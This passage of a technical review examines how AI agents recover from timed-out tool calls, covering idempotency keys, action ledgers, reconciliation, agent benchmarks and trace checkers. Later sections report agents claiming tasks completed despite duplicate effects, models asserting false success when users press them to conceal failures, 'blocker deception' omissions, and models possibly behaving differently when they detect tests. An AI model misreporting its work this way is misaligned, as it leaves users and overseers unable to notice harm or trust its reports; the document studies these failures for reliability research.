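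Sah and colleagues kept the list of used keys in the server's memory and did not test what happens when the server restarts. In four workflows they interrupted a multi-step change halfway through, and neither plain repetition nor keys attached to each call recovered any runs. A key for one call does not ensure that the remaining steps are completed, which Li's third condition requires of the service. Checking the state before repeating recovered 25.89% of the runs, all from a cloud deployment in which a public query showed that the new service was already running. In a Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, so the agent would have needed a way to remove the file as well as knowledge of the state.

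### Looking up the request itself

If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the caller has to find out what happened to the request. An authoritative status lookup covers requests that have not yet committed, which a list of refunds leaves out. In the simulator of Liu and colleagues, the lookup reads the internal state of the original operation. It returns "not executed" only if the operation has ended without an effect and cannot commit later, and it returns a different answer if the operation is still in progress.

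The answer "no such request" justifies a repeat only if the service also promises to refuse the original request from then on. A service may truthfully return that answer a second before the original arrives.

Even a perfect lookup cannot prevent duplicates that the caller didn't cause. Li gave agents a simulated source that showed even requests in flight. Only 87% of runs ended with every effect occurring exactly once, because the network sometimes duplicated requests that had no key. When software attached a key to every write, the figure was 99%.

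Where no lookup exists, a caller can write its own identifier into whatever it creates. Slides from a UT Austin course show this for a GitHub pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code. The caller hides a marker in the pull request's text that names the task and the exact version of the code. After a timeout, it searches for the marker. If a pull request has the marker and the right contents, the caller adopts it. If no pull request has the marker, the caller creates one. If the marker is there but the contents differ, the caller stops and reports the mismatch.

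This procedure is certain to end with one pull request, wherever the last attempt stopped, only if the search shows every existing pull request and no earlier request is still on its way. The slides' claim that it always does is too strong.

A service can also accept a condition, such as "refund 80 dollars only if this order has no refund yet". If calls 1 and 3 both include the condition, and the service checks it and commits the refund in a single step, at most one call succeeds, whichever arrives first. If the service refuses call 3, the agent knows that a refund exists, though a colleague may have made it.

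### When a repeat is justified

Liu and colleagues' rule for justified repeats requires either a valid key or proof that the original attempt ended without taking effect. The HTTP standard's two exceptions for POST are similar, but its phrase "never applied" does not explicitly rule out a request that the server will apply later.

The protection has exact limits. The repeat must use the key of the original request, for the same operation and the same contents, within the period for which the service keeps the key. A different key does not count, and neither does a key added to the repeat of an original that had none. Applied to the moment after the empty list in call 2, the scoring scheme of Liu and colleagues gives these numbers of refunds:

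| What the agent does next | History A: never ran | History B: committed, list out of date | History C: still in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeats with the key of call 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| repeats without a key or with a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| leaves the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| reports the refund as made | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Call 1 had no key, so the agent in the log could not use the option in the top row. It could have justified call 3 only by excluding histories B and C, for example with an authoritative lookup, or by waiting out a documented limit on processing time and visibility lag. Otherwise it had to report the outcome as unresolved. Both this and the bottom row can leave the customer unpaid, but only the report prompts somebody to investigate.

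The rule ignores probability, so a repeat with a one-in-a-million chance of a duplicate is as unjustified as one with an even chance. A shop could sensibly accept the smaller risk for 80 dollars, but it would need an estimate of that risk, and the agent's log does not contain one. The rule also does not cover what to do when a repeat is not justified. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, an agent that waited got no further information, so they could not measure how much waiting would have helped.

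### Writing the action down first

A program can't use keys, markers or identifiers that it lost in a crash. An action ledger is a durable record, kept by the caller, of what it intends to do and what resulted. It is separate from the payment service's own ledger, which records what the service did. No transaction can cover both the caller's disk and someone else's service, so it matters whether the caller writes to its ledger before or after making the call.

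| Order | What a crash between the steps leaves | Mistake if the caller trusts its own record |
|---|---|---|
| write to the ledger, then call | an entry for a refund that may not exist | it never makes the refund |
| call, then write to the ledger | a refund without an entry | it makes the refund again |

Writing the log entry before acting is better because it leaves a record of the uncertainty, but the entry proves only that the caller meant to act. After a restart, the caller has to check its unfinished entries against the service, a step called reconciliation. UT Austin's slides rank even a receipt for a finished action below what the service itself shows.

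Stripe recommends reconciliation when a caller still has no answer 24 hours after the original request. The caller should stop repeating the request, with either the old key or a new one. It should look for the refund, check the request in Stripe's dashboard, and use webhooks, which are messages Stripe sends when something changes. If the caller put its own identifier in the request, it can use that to match the refund in a webhook to its own entry. If the outcome is still unclear, the caller should contact Stripe support before trying again.

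Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested what each safeguard contributes. The software checks whether an action is authorised, writes it to a ledger, marks it as in flight, and sends it with an idempotency key to a test service that honours such keys. After a crash, the software queries the service and records the effect as present, absent or unknown. Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases and replayed them while injecting faults such as crashes and lost responses. A separate record on the service's side showed which effects had actually occurred.

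In 200 trials with a crash after the effect or a repeated delivery, the full system produced no repeated effects, while each of three simpler versions without a durable ledger entry or keys produced 117. When Xu switched off only the reconciliation, there were still no repeated effects, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the effect, the software could not determine whether the action had occurred. In a later test with lost or delayed responses, the full system repeated effects in 0 of 100 trials and each simpler version in 66 of 100. Without reconciliation, the outcome was unknown in every observed trial of that test.

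At least in this design, suppressing duplicates therefore does not reveal the outcome. When a request for an unfinished action came in again, Xu's software reported the state as ambiguous and did not resend the action, so the outcome stayed unknown even though the software had keys it could have used to find out. A caller that follows Li's policy would resend the request under the same key and learn the outcome from the response, provided that the service returns it.

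With its safeguards, the full system ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest version, which checked and recorded almost nothing. It also marked an action as complete only after saving the evidence, so when Xu made writes of that evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The 24 cases, the software and the test service all come from one author, and the thousands of trials repeat the same few inputs, so the rates of 0% and 100% describe this system and do not show what rates to expect elsewhere.

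The test with lost or delayed responses supports the use of conditions. The simpler versions repeated every appended alert and every ticket update, but they repeated none of the changes that the service accepted only from a particular earlier state.

### A ledger that forgets timeouts

Cloudflare's *Actions* documents a ledger for agents that run on the company's servers. If the developer gives an action a key, the software writes a "pending" row before it runs the action's code and marks the row as settled on success. If the same key comes up again, the software returns the stored result.

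If the machine crashes while the code is running, the row stays pending. For the next five minutes, a repeat returns an error to the model saying that the state is unknown. After that, the software runs the action again if the developer supplied an explicit key. Cloudflare treats the key as the developer's assurance that running the action again is safe. But if the code throws an error or exceeds its time limit (30 seconds by default), the software deletes the row so that the model can retry.

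After a timeout, as after a crash, the caller doesn't know whether the payment service made the refund. Suppose the refund commits at second 29 and the answer would have arrived at second 31. The call times out at second 30, and the ledger loses its only entry for the refund. If the model repeats the call, the software finds no row and runs the code again, and the customer receives 160 dollars although the action had a key. The software signals the running code to stop, but this cannot recall a request that the payment service already has. The documentation guarantees at most one effect only "on the happy path", that is, when nothing goes wrong. To be safe after a timeout, the developer's code must also pass a key to the payment service, and the service must honour it. The service can then use that key to prevent a duplicate refund, while the key in Cloudflare's ledger only avoids a repeated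 call.

### A published algorithm, line by line

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combine checking and keys in a wrapper around the tool. The caller supplies the action a, a key k, a maximum number of rounds N, and a verifier. The verifier is a read-only check that returns true, false or unknown depending on whether the required effect is in place. The printed algorithm has these steps.

| Step | What the algorithm does | What follows |
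|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends a with key k | |
| 2 | starts a round by reading the response; if it is a success, returns "success" | the verifier never runs, so a false success gets through |
| 3 | if the response is a definite failure, returns "failure" | right only if that error excludes an effect |
| 4 | if the response is ambiguous, waits and runs the verifier | the result may be out of date |
| 5 | if the verifier returns true, returns "success" | |
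| 6 | if it returns unknown, starts the next round without sending anything | |
| 7 | if it returns false, sends a again with key k and starts the next round | safe if the service honours k, otherwise a possible duplicate |
| 8 | after N rounds, returns "failure" | wrong if the action took effect |

The verifier has three possible answers, including "unknown" for an inconclusive state, but the algorithm has only two, so step 8 turns an "unknown" in the last round into "failure". The algorithm also reads responses only at the start of a round, so it never reads the response to a request sent in round N, the last round. With N = 1, the setting in the experiments, it would return "failure" after every repeat, including those that worked. A corrected version would read the last response, run the verifier once more, and return "unknown" if neither settled the outcome.

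The way the key is built makes the false "failure" more dangerous. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents and a "timestamp bucket", which is the time rounded to some interval. The key stays the same within one run of the algorithm, but a model that receives "failure" may call the tool again, and the wrapper then recomputes the key. If the interval is one minute, a refund first sent at 12:00:50 and requested again at 12:01:05 has two different keys, and the service may pay both. A longer interval makes this rarer but also merges more separate refunds that the shop owes, and a retry can still cross a boundary. Cloudflare's documentation tells developers never to use a timestamp as a key, since it changes between attempts.

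Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in 300 simulated runs with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. They did 25 runs for each combination of two tasks, three fault levels and two methods. The tasks were the invoice task and a customer task, in which the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced duplicates from 72% of runs to 20% in the customer task, and also brought them down to 20% in the invoice task. The share of customer runs that ended in the correct state rose from 64% to 100%.

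The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's advantage, because the baseline model was instructed to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. Success also depended on the final state of the simulated world, so a wrapper that wrongly returned "failure" would not be scored lower for that alone. Duplicates still occurred in a fifth of the runs at the highest fault level, possibly in part because the model called the tool again after a false "failure".

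A separate test on the customer task, at the middle fault level, compared three versions.

| Version | Correct final state | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| repeats without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| checks and never repeats | about 80% | 20% |
| checks, then repeats if the effect seems absent | about 72% | about 28% |

Most of the gain came from checking, and the version that also repeated the call did slightly worse than the one that did not. An eight-point gap on one task with one model may be chance. But repeating could do worse if the check sometimes missed an effect that had occurred, because the wrapper might then act again.

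## What language-model agents do after an uncertain result

A language model has to decide what to do after a timeout unless a wrapper checks and repeats calls for it. Li measured these decisions in Limbo, the simulated environment whose hidden ledger records every committed effect. The September 2026 results cover nine models from five companies and 25,930 episodes, each of which is one agent's attempt at one task.

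### How Limbo tests an agent

Limbo's six services handle social media posts, card charges, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. In a typical task, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket with the links and emails a summary. The longest task has about ten writes across five services. Every instruction ends with a request to perform each action exactly once.

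Besides the services' own tools, the agent has three general ones. It can wait, which moves a simulated clock forward. It can ask an on-call operator, who looks up what actually happened to every write that returned an error and replies after 15 simulated minutes. It ends the task by filing a report with a status (completed, partial or failed) and a list of the operations whose outcome it is unsure about.

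In most episodes, the simulator attaches one fault to one chosen write. There are twelve types of fault.

| What the agent receives | What happened to the write |
|---|---|
| timeout | it never ran |
| timeout | it ran, but the answer got lost |
| timeout | it ran 90 seconds after the request |
| timeout | it ran between 40 seconds and 2 hours after the request |
| HTTP 500 | it never ran |
| HTTP 500 | it ran |
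| timeout on a batch | the first half ran |
| success | it ran twice |
| one of four clear refusals, such as a rate limit | it never ran |

A program then compares the ledger with the task, so no language model judges the result. Every model encounters the same faults on the same writes, so their rates can be compared directly.

### Faults that a read-back resolves and faults that it does not

Li pools six of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as frontier models and treats GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as weaker. He leaves GPT-4.1 out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes. The table shows how often the agents duplicated an effect when they used the services as designed, with keys on only a few writes.

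| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| lost acknowledgement after a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| HTTP 500 although the write committed | 8% | 47% |
| late commit after 90 seconds | 56% | about 70% |
| double delivery | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, frontier models nearly always did a read to check whether the write had gone through. If the write had committed and only the response was lost, the read usually showed the effect and the agent moved on. Weaker models checked less often and were much more easily misled by a 500 error. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini got a 500 for an email that had gone out and immediately sent it again.

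Checking before retrying can still produce a duplicate when the original request commits late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 published a release note on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the note, and published it again. The original request committed 90 seconds after it was sent, so the note appeared twice. Given the same task and fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead, and the note appeared once. Across all models, repeating the write within a minute of a late-commit timeout led to a duplicate in 69% of 297 episodes. Of the 84 episodes in which the agent never repeated the write, 99% ended with exactly one effect.

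Among the frontier models, GPT-6 Astra duplicated the write in 25% of late-commit episodes and Grok 4.7 in 72%. With double delivery, the rates were almost the same, at roughly 75%, because the agent receives an ordinary success and has no sign of a problem. Only an idempotency key sent with the first attempt prevents this duplicate, so the rate presumably reflects the share of targeted writes that don't accept a key and can't safely be repeated.

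Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicates each factor explains. For faults that an immediate read-back resolves, the choice of model accounts for 53% of the explained variation and the service's contract (whether the service accepts keys and what its reads show) for 30%. For late commits and double delivery, the model accounts for 8% and the contract for 81%. These shares depend on which models and services the experiment includes. When Li included only frontier models, the model's share for resolvable faults fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%.

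That second analysis compared a minimal program around the model with three production harnesses, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The harness explained 3% of the variation for resolvable faults and none of it for other faults. The duplicate rate was 26% in the minimal program and between 27% and 30% in the production harnesses. But Li had restricted all of them to Limbo's tools and given them the same opening instructions, which removes some of the usual differences between harnesses.

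A harness can do harm by automatically repeating failed calls. When Li added the retries that many software libraries perform by default, the share of episodes that succeeded without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. With these retries, every lost acknowledgement led to a duplicate before the model saw an error.

### Why a lagging read did worse than no read

Frontier models' non-idempotent writes ended in duplicates in 31% of episodes when the only available read was eventually consistent, and in 13% when there was no read. These rates cover lost acknowledgements, misleading 500 errors, late commits and interrupted batches.

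The agents' actions explain this result. Without a way to check, they asked the operator, who knows the true outcome, in 87% of episodes. With a lagging read, they used it in 89% of episodes and often treated an empty result as permission to repeat the write. The operator's 15-minute delay may also have helped, because a request that commits after 90 seconds has finished by then.

Lag is only part of the problem. Writes with a strongly consistent read still had a duplicate rate of 28%, hardly better than 31%, because even a current list leaves out a request that has not committed yet. The comparison therefore supports a broader conclusion, that agents in Limbo did better when they asked somebody who knew than when they checked for themselves. Asking requires that such a person exists, and the 13% comes from posts on X alone, the only kind of write in Limbo that agents could not read back.

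Telling a model that software will check before a repeat can affect its behavior in the same way as a read. Li tested a guard, a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The guard attaches keys where the service accepts them, reads before allowing an identical repeat, and tells the model when an outcome is unknown. It raised the success rate of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%. But after GPT-6 Sol read that the guard would check before any repeat, it asked the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's read was no better at detecting requests in flight than the model's own.

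Agents were no more careful with irreversible writes, such as emails, than with reversible ones. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an irreversible write without checking in 9.6% of episodes and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Keys on every write

In Limbo's original services, two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key. Li changed the services so that all eleven accepted one, added a sentence about the key to each tool's description, and changed nothing else. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

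| Fault | Few writes accept keys | Every write accepts keys |
|---|---|---|
| lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% |
| misleading HTTP 500 | 21% | 6% |
| late commit | 61% | 9% |
| double delivery | 74% | 7% |

These figures pool four models, including MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, so the left column differs from the frontier rates above. The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes, though nobody told them to.

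The remaining late-commit duplicates came from the agents' handling of the keys. Li examined 490 repeats after late commits. In 432 of them the agent reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In the other two the agent made up a new key for the repeat, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. Li suggests that the harness fix one key for each intended action and replace whatever key the model supplies on a repeat. The harness would then need to recognise which calls belong to the same action, which is also the difficulty with keys computed from a request's contents.

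### The price of waiting

To measure the overhead of waiting for late commits, Li used a harness that assumes a maximum commit delay D. When the agent tries to repeat a write whose outcome is unknown, the harness blocks the repeat until D plus the documented visibility lag has passed since the original request. It then does a read and allows the repeat only if the write's effect is missing.

With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, the result depended on whether D was longer than the delay. When D was 60 seconds, 43% of episodes ended with the task done and no duplicate. When D was 120 seconds, 99% did, and an episode took 3.8 simulated minutes on average instead of 2.9.

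In a second version, the delays varied between 40 seconds and 2 hours and followed a log-uniform distribution, which means that the logarithm of the delay is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. A delay between 1 and 2 minutes is then as likely as one between 10 and 20. The probability that a delay δ is at most D is the distance from ln 40 to ln D as a share of the whole range:

P(δ ≤ D) = ln(D / 40) / ln(7200 / 40).

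For one hour, D is 3,600 seconds, and the formula gives

ln 90 / ln 180 = 4.50 / 5.19 ≈ 0.87.

An hour's wait should therefore cover about 87% of delays. In Li's experiment it covered 82%.

| Assumed longest delay | Share covered by the formula | Share covered in the sampled worlds | Task done without a duplicate | Simulated time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8% | 12% | 42% | 2.9 min |
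| 5 minutes | 39% | 50% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 62% | 71% | 14.3 min |
| 1 hour | 87% | 82% | 84% | 49.9 min |

The gap between 87% and 82% is small enough to be chance. All four sampled shares are consistent with a set of 34 delays, of which 4, 17, 21 and 28 fell within the four time bounds. The formula predicts that between 29 and 30 would fall within an hour, with a standard deviation of about two. Four models and several waiting policies faced the same 34 delays, so the large number of episodes does not make the 82% more precise.

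Episodes with short waits succeeded more often than the waits covered the delay, partly because some writes accept a key or can be repeated safely, and because some agents never tried to repeat a write. When every write accepted a key and the guard attached it, 94% of episodes succeeded under the same delays, in 1.5 simulated minutes. A harness given the exact time each request would commit reached 99% but took 19.5 minutes, because the slow requests still had to finish.

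Li chose the distribution of delays without measuring a real service, and the success rates depend on its shape.

### How far the rates carry over

The duplicate rates apply to episodes in which the fault occurred, and nobody has published how often each fault occurs in real services. If one write in a thousand committed late, an agent that duplicates 56% of such writes would duplicate about one write in 1,800, and about one in 18 workflows of 100 writes would contain a duplicate. If late commits were ten times rarer, about one in 180 such workflows would. In Limbo's fault-free episodes, agents produced no duplicates.

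Limbo does not test whether agents lose track of a timeout during long tasks. An agent with ten writes still has the timeout in its context when it writes its final report. After several hundred calls, the harness may have summarised the early part of the log, and the summary may omit the timeout. Limbo also has only twelve task templates, and episodes from the same template tend to end alike, so the uncertainty is larger than the number of episodes suggests. For GPT-6 Astra's 25% rate under late commits, the 95% interval is 13% to 42%.

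The sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once made the agents more careful. When Li removed only that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back resolves. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. Late-commit duplicates rose from 58% to 71%. Users rarely write such a sentence, so Limbo's main figures are probably too low in this respect.

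When Li deleted every statement about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions, duplicates on the affected episodes rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent left the rate at 24%, perhaps because the models already assumed this. Five sentences of general advice, including a reminder that a timeout does not prove failure, raised the success rate of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 67% but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77%.

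Real services may be easier or harder to handle than Limbo's simulated ones. Limbo's services honour every key, document their lag correctly, and come with an operator who always tells the truth. But a real service may offer clues that were deliberately left out of the simulator, such as an error message that names the step at which the request failed.

### One decision at a time

*Did It Happen?* (2026), a study by Shengyao Sun, examines only how models recover from a single ambiguous response. As Li and Liu and colleagues describe it, Sun gave models the same response in pairs of matched worlds, one in which the call had executed and one in which it had not. The 81 templates came from software engineering. Five model endpoints repeated the call blindly about half the time, unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. The pairs expose both models that always repeat the call,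 which creates a duplicate if it had executed, and models that never repeat it, which leaves the work undone if it had not.

Sun's results differ less from the 0.5% for frontier models in Limbo than they seem to, because Limbo's agents could nearly always query the service and Sun's models also did better once they had a status query. Sun's study excluded visibility lag and partial completion, so it does not cover the cases in which a query returns a misleading answer.

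Liu and colleagues extend Sun's design in *RetryBench* to pending requests and outdated reads. The tasks are to start an automated build, open an issue, create a release and post a review comment. The model is told that a call timed out and that a lookup found nothing, and it then makes one choice. The simulator replays that choice in three worlds that match histories A, B and C of the refund log. Each choice leaves the same number of effects as it did for the refund, but the score also depends on whether the model treated the task as finished.

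| Choice | Justified repeat? | Worlds with one effect and the recovery closed |
|---|---|---|
| repeat with the original key | yes | 3 of 3 |
| repeat without a key or with another key | no | 1 of 3 |
| wait, or leave the matter unresolved | no repeat | 0 of 3 |
| stop and treat the task as done | no repeat | 2 of 3 |

Repeating a request without the right key succeeds in the world where the original request failed for good, but Liu and colleagues still score the repeat as unjustified. The model had the same information in all three worlds and would have made the same choice in each, so it succeeded in that one by luck. A test that counted only that success would reward a habit that produces duplicates in the other two.

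Averaging over the three worlds penalises an unprotected repeat, which creates a duplicate in two of them, but the size of the penalty depends on how the worlds are weighted. A tester who believed that 98% of timeouts come from requests that failed for good would give an unprotected repeat a score of 98%. The rule about justification gives the same result whatever the weights, but it applies only to repeats. A model that stops and treats the task as done ends correctly in two of the three worlds, and the score for a correct and closed recovery does not measure whether the model had grounds for closing it.

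In the first of their two studies, Liu and colleagues gave the model everything it needed to repeat a request safely. The prompt contained the original request's key and explained that a different key would give no protection. Some versions also included a second, useless key, which was described in varying ways. A real agent could find such a key in a log entry about another operation. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the right key in all 40 decisions under every description, but GPT-5.6 Luna did not.

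| Description of the useless key | Safe repeat | Unjustified repeat | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| no second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

All 11 unjustified repeats used the useless key. Replaying the 40 decisions in the bottom row produced one effect and a closed recovery in 41 of 120 cases, 30 from the ten safe repeats and 11 from luck. Neither description in the middle rows led to duplicates, but with "Unrelated" the model left almost half of the tasks unresolved although it had a safe way to finish them, so counting duplicates is not enough.

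Three further phrasings of each kind gave similar results. Luna repeated safely in 27 of 120 decisions when the useless key was described as a kind of "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when it was described neutrally as a "key string". Results also varied between phrasings of the same kind. "Not suggested for use" led to safe repeats in 39 of 40 decisions, and "not an endorsement" in 25 of 40. The models answered without a reasoning phase and with at most 256 tokens of output, so Luna might choose better with a reasoning phase and a higher output limit.

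In the second study, no key was available, and the prompt either called the evidence "weak" without explanation or did not mention its quality. Liu and colleagues tested all 24 orders in which the prompt could list the four possible actions. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 repeated the call less often when "retry" was listed first.

| Model and prompt | Repeats when "retry" came first | Repeats when it came later |
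|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, evidence called weak | 38 of 48 | 139 of 144 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no mention | 39 of 48 | 142 of 144 |
| GPT-5.4, evidence called weak | 27 of 48 | 112 of 144 |
| GPT-5.4, no mention | 28 of 48 | 123 of 144 |

The differences came mainly from the build and review tasks. None of these repeats had a key, or proof that the original request had failed, but the prompt did not explain that the lookup might be out of date or that the request might still be running, so Liu and colleagues do not call either order better. The result matters for the reliability of agents because an irrelevant detail moved the rate by 17 to 27 percentage points.

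An agent's behavior in a single decision may not predict what it does over a whole episode. In a control experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In Limbo, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model duplicated writes in 65% of late-commit episodes. The tasks, prompts and settings differ, so the comparison does not show why the results differ. An agent that declines to act at one step can still repeat the write a few steps later, after a read returns an empty result.

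### The final report as a claim

An agent usually ends a task by reporting what it did. This report is weaker evidence than a tool's return value, because the model writes it from return values that can themselves be wrong. In Limbo's main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a reader of the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge or a second email.

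The 90% covers both double deliveries and late commits, and not all of these reports were careless. After a double delivery, the agent had seen one request and one success, so "completed" was the natural conclusion from its log. After a late commit, the agent knew that a write had timed out and that it had resent the write without a key, so it could have put the write on the list of uncertain operations.

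A report can be true when the agent files it and become false later. In the LinkedIn episode, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the release as announced, and the trace shows the original request committing after that report. The note may have been on LinkedIn only once when the agent reported it, but the late commit added another copy.

Models also report success after failures they have seen. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. An attachment was missing, a test program had crashed, or a web page had not loaded. The model saw the request and the failed call, then had to answer the user. Human annotators marked whether each of 3,600 responses claimed a success that the evidence did not support, and whether it contained made-up details.

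| Instructions to the model | False success | Made-up details | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| also: claim nothing unobserved, and disclose the limitation | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

User pressure accounts for most of the false successes. The tasks fall into five equal groups. One is neutral, and in the other four the user expects a certain answer, is in a hurry, demands a choice between fixed options, or asks the model to conceal the failure. Under ordinary instructions, the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested had a false-success rate of 28.5% overall and 85.0% when the user demanded a choice. The rate was close to zero in the neutral group and when the user was in a hurry or expected a certain answer. If it was exactly zero in those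 three groups, it must have been about 57% when the user asked the model to conceal the failure.

Better models did not make fewer false claims of success in this test. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed a false success in 34.0% of responses, compared with 6.0% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The four fields brought every model's rate to 2% or less.

The improvement resembles what Sethi and colleagues achieved by requiring a status line, and it has the same weakness. Every task is blocked, so the test does not show whether the four fields would make a model doubt a call that worked. The annotators could also recognise the responses with four fields by their format, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how often two annotators agreed. The main limitation is that the tools in these tasks failed openly. The benchmark contains no lost acknowledgements or late commits, after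 which "the refund failed" would be as unsupported as "the refund went through".

A report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. The agent in the refund log could write "I refunded 80 dollars and emailed the customer", which is true in histories A, B and C. But this leaves out that an earlier request for the same refund timed out, the one fact that would prompt the shop to check for a second payment.

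OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", a related kind of omission in which a model doesn't mention an obstacle that stopped its work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. They performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Newer and more capable models therefore don't necessarily give more complete reports.

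According to Mowshowitz's summary, the same system card records more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, it could omit things more often in ordinary use than the tests suggest.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, but the model still decides what counts as an obstacle worth mentioning. Li recommends that harnesses show uncertain outcomes to the user as well as to the model. Since the harness keeps the log, it can list every write that timed out or that the agent sent twice, even if the model's summary leaves them out.

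## How trace checkers read return values, and the wrong verdicts that follow

A rule such as "at most one refund per order" is about refunds, but a log contains only requests and return values, so every checker needs a convention for which log entries make "refunded" true. The checker's author usually sets this convention when defining the basic facts, before anyone writes a rule, so it is easy to overlook. The convention hardly matters when a call returned a truthful "ok", but it can decide the verdict when a call timed out.

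### From log entries to facts

AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, offers ready-made tests on a log. Called(t) is true if the log contains a call to tool t. CalledN compares the number of calls to t with a given number, and Before compares the positions of the first calls to two tools. These three tests ignore the result of a call. CalledWithResult checks it, and by default the result must match the given value exactly. A response that contains "ok" and a refund number would not match "ok" unless the developer supplied a looser comparison. Developers can also write their own tests, which may read anything in the log.

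Every rule is either true or false of a finished log. Elkoussy and Perez call the recorded trace "fully observable", which is correct for the log's fields but not for the effects of the tool calls. Their arithmetic tools have no lasting effects, so the distinction made no difference in their experiments.

The rules that Elkoussy and Perez generate for scoring an agent check only the names, arguments, order and counts of its tool calls, not the return values. One group of rules requires exactly as many calls to each tool as a model solution contains, so an agent that safely repeated a lost refund request under its original idempotency key would lose points for the extra call. The same score serves as a reward in training, so training with tools that can time out could discourage safe repeats. Elkoussy and Perez leave open whether their findings carry over to tools that partially fail.

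*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses similar tests. Call(T) is true when the agent invokes tool T, Cnt(T) is the number of calls to T so far, and OutHas(T, p) checks a result against a pattern. The paper's checker has more verdicts than true and false, because a later call may still fulfill a rule that the agent has not yet fulfilled. These extra verdicts don't cover doubt about the effects of calls already in the log. Call 3 of the refund log permanently violates the rule Cnt(refund) ≤ 1.

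Xiao and colleagues also let a developer attach an assumption about the environment to each rule. For example, a developer could assume that no refund call times out. Call 1 would then permanently violate the assumption, and the checker would report a failure of the environment, not a violation by the agent. That avoids a wrong verdict on the refund count, but the checker would not enforce the rule for the rest of the run, even if the log later shows two acknowledged refunds.

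Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks temporal rules over data. Their software first uses keywords in tool names to sort calls into classes, such as destructive actions and approvals. For the general rules, it then drops the calls' arguments and results. In the STAC run where the agent confirmed a deletion before carrying it out, four calls become two events, an approval and a destructive action. confirm_for_deletion counts as an approval because of its name. If it had timed out or returned "denied", MonPoly would have received the same two events and raised no alarm.

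The rule "no destructive action without an earlier approval" needs different evidence for the action and the approval. A request to delete something is enough evidence for the action, because an unapproved attempt deserves an alarm whether or not the deletion went through. A request for approval is not enough evidence for the approval, because it doesn't show that approval was given. Errors from treating such a request as an approval had little chance to appear in the recorded runs, since explicit approvals occur in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs and in only 6 of the 483 STAC runs.

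Some narrower rules in the same study do read results. One raises an alarm if the agent sends money to a payee who has not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with an alarm on every transfer, it cut alarms on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison had only 25 harmless runs, but across all the models in AgentDojo, the narrower rule removed the alarm from 75 of 700 harmless banking runs and added none. If the account lookup timed out, the rule would raise a false alarm on a legitimate transfer because it had not seen the payee, whereas a missing approval could go unnoticed.

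### A rule that a timeout almost passes

Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, checks each call before it runs and has the model choose again if the call would break a rule. Its log entries contain the tool, the arguments, the output, and values that Agent-C read from the tools' state just before the call. One published rule, for a simulated shop, lets the agent read an order only if the order exists and the agent has already looked up the customer by email. The lookup's output must also equal the ID of the order's owner and differ from "Error: user not found".

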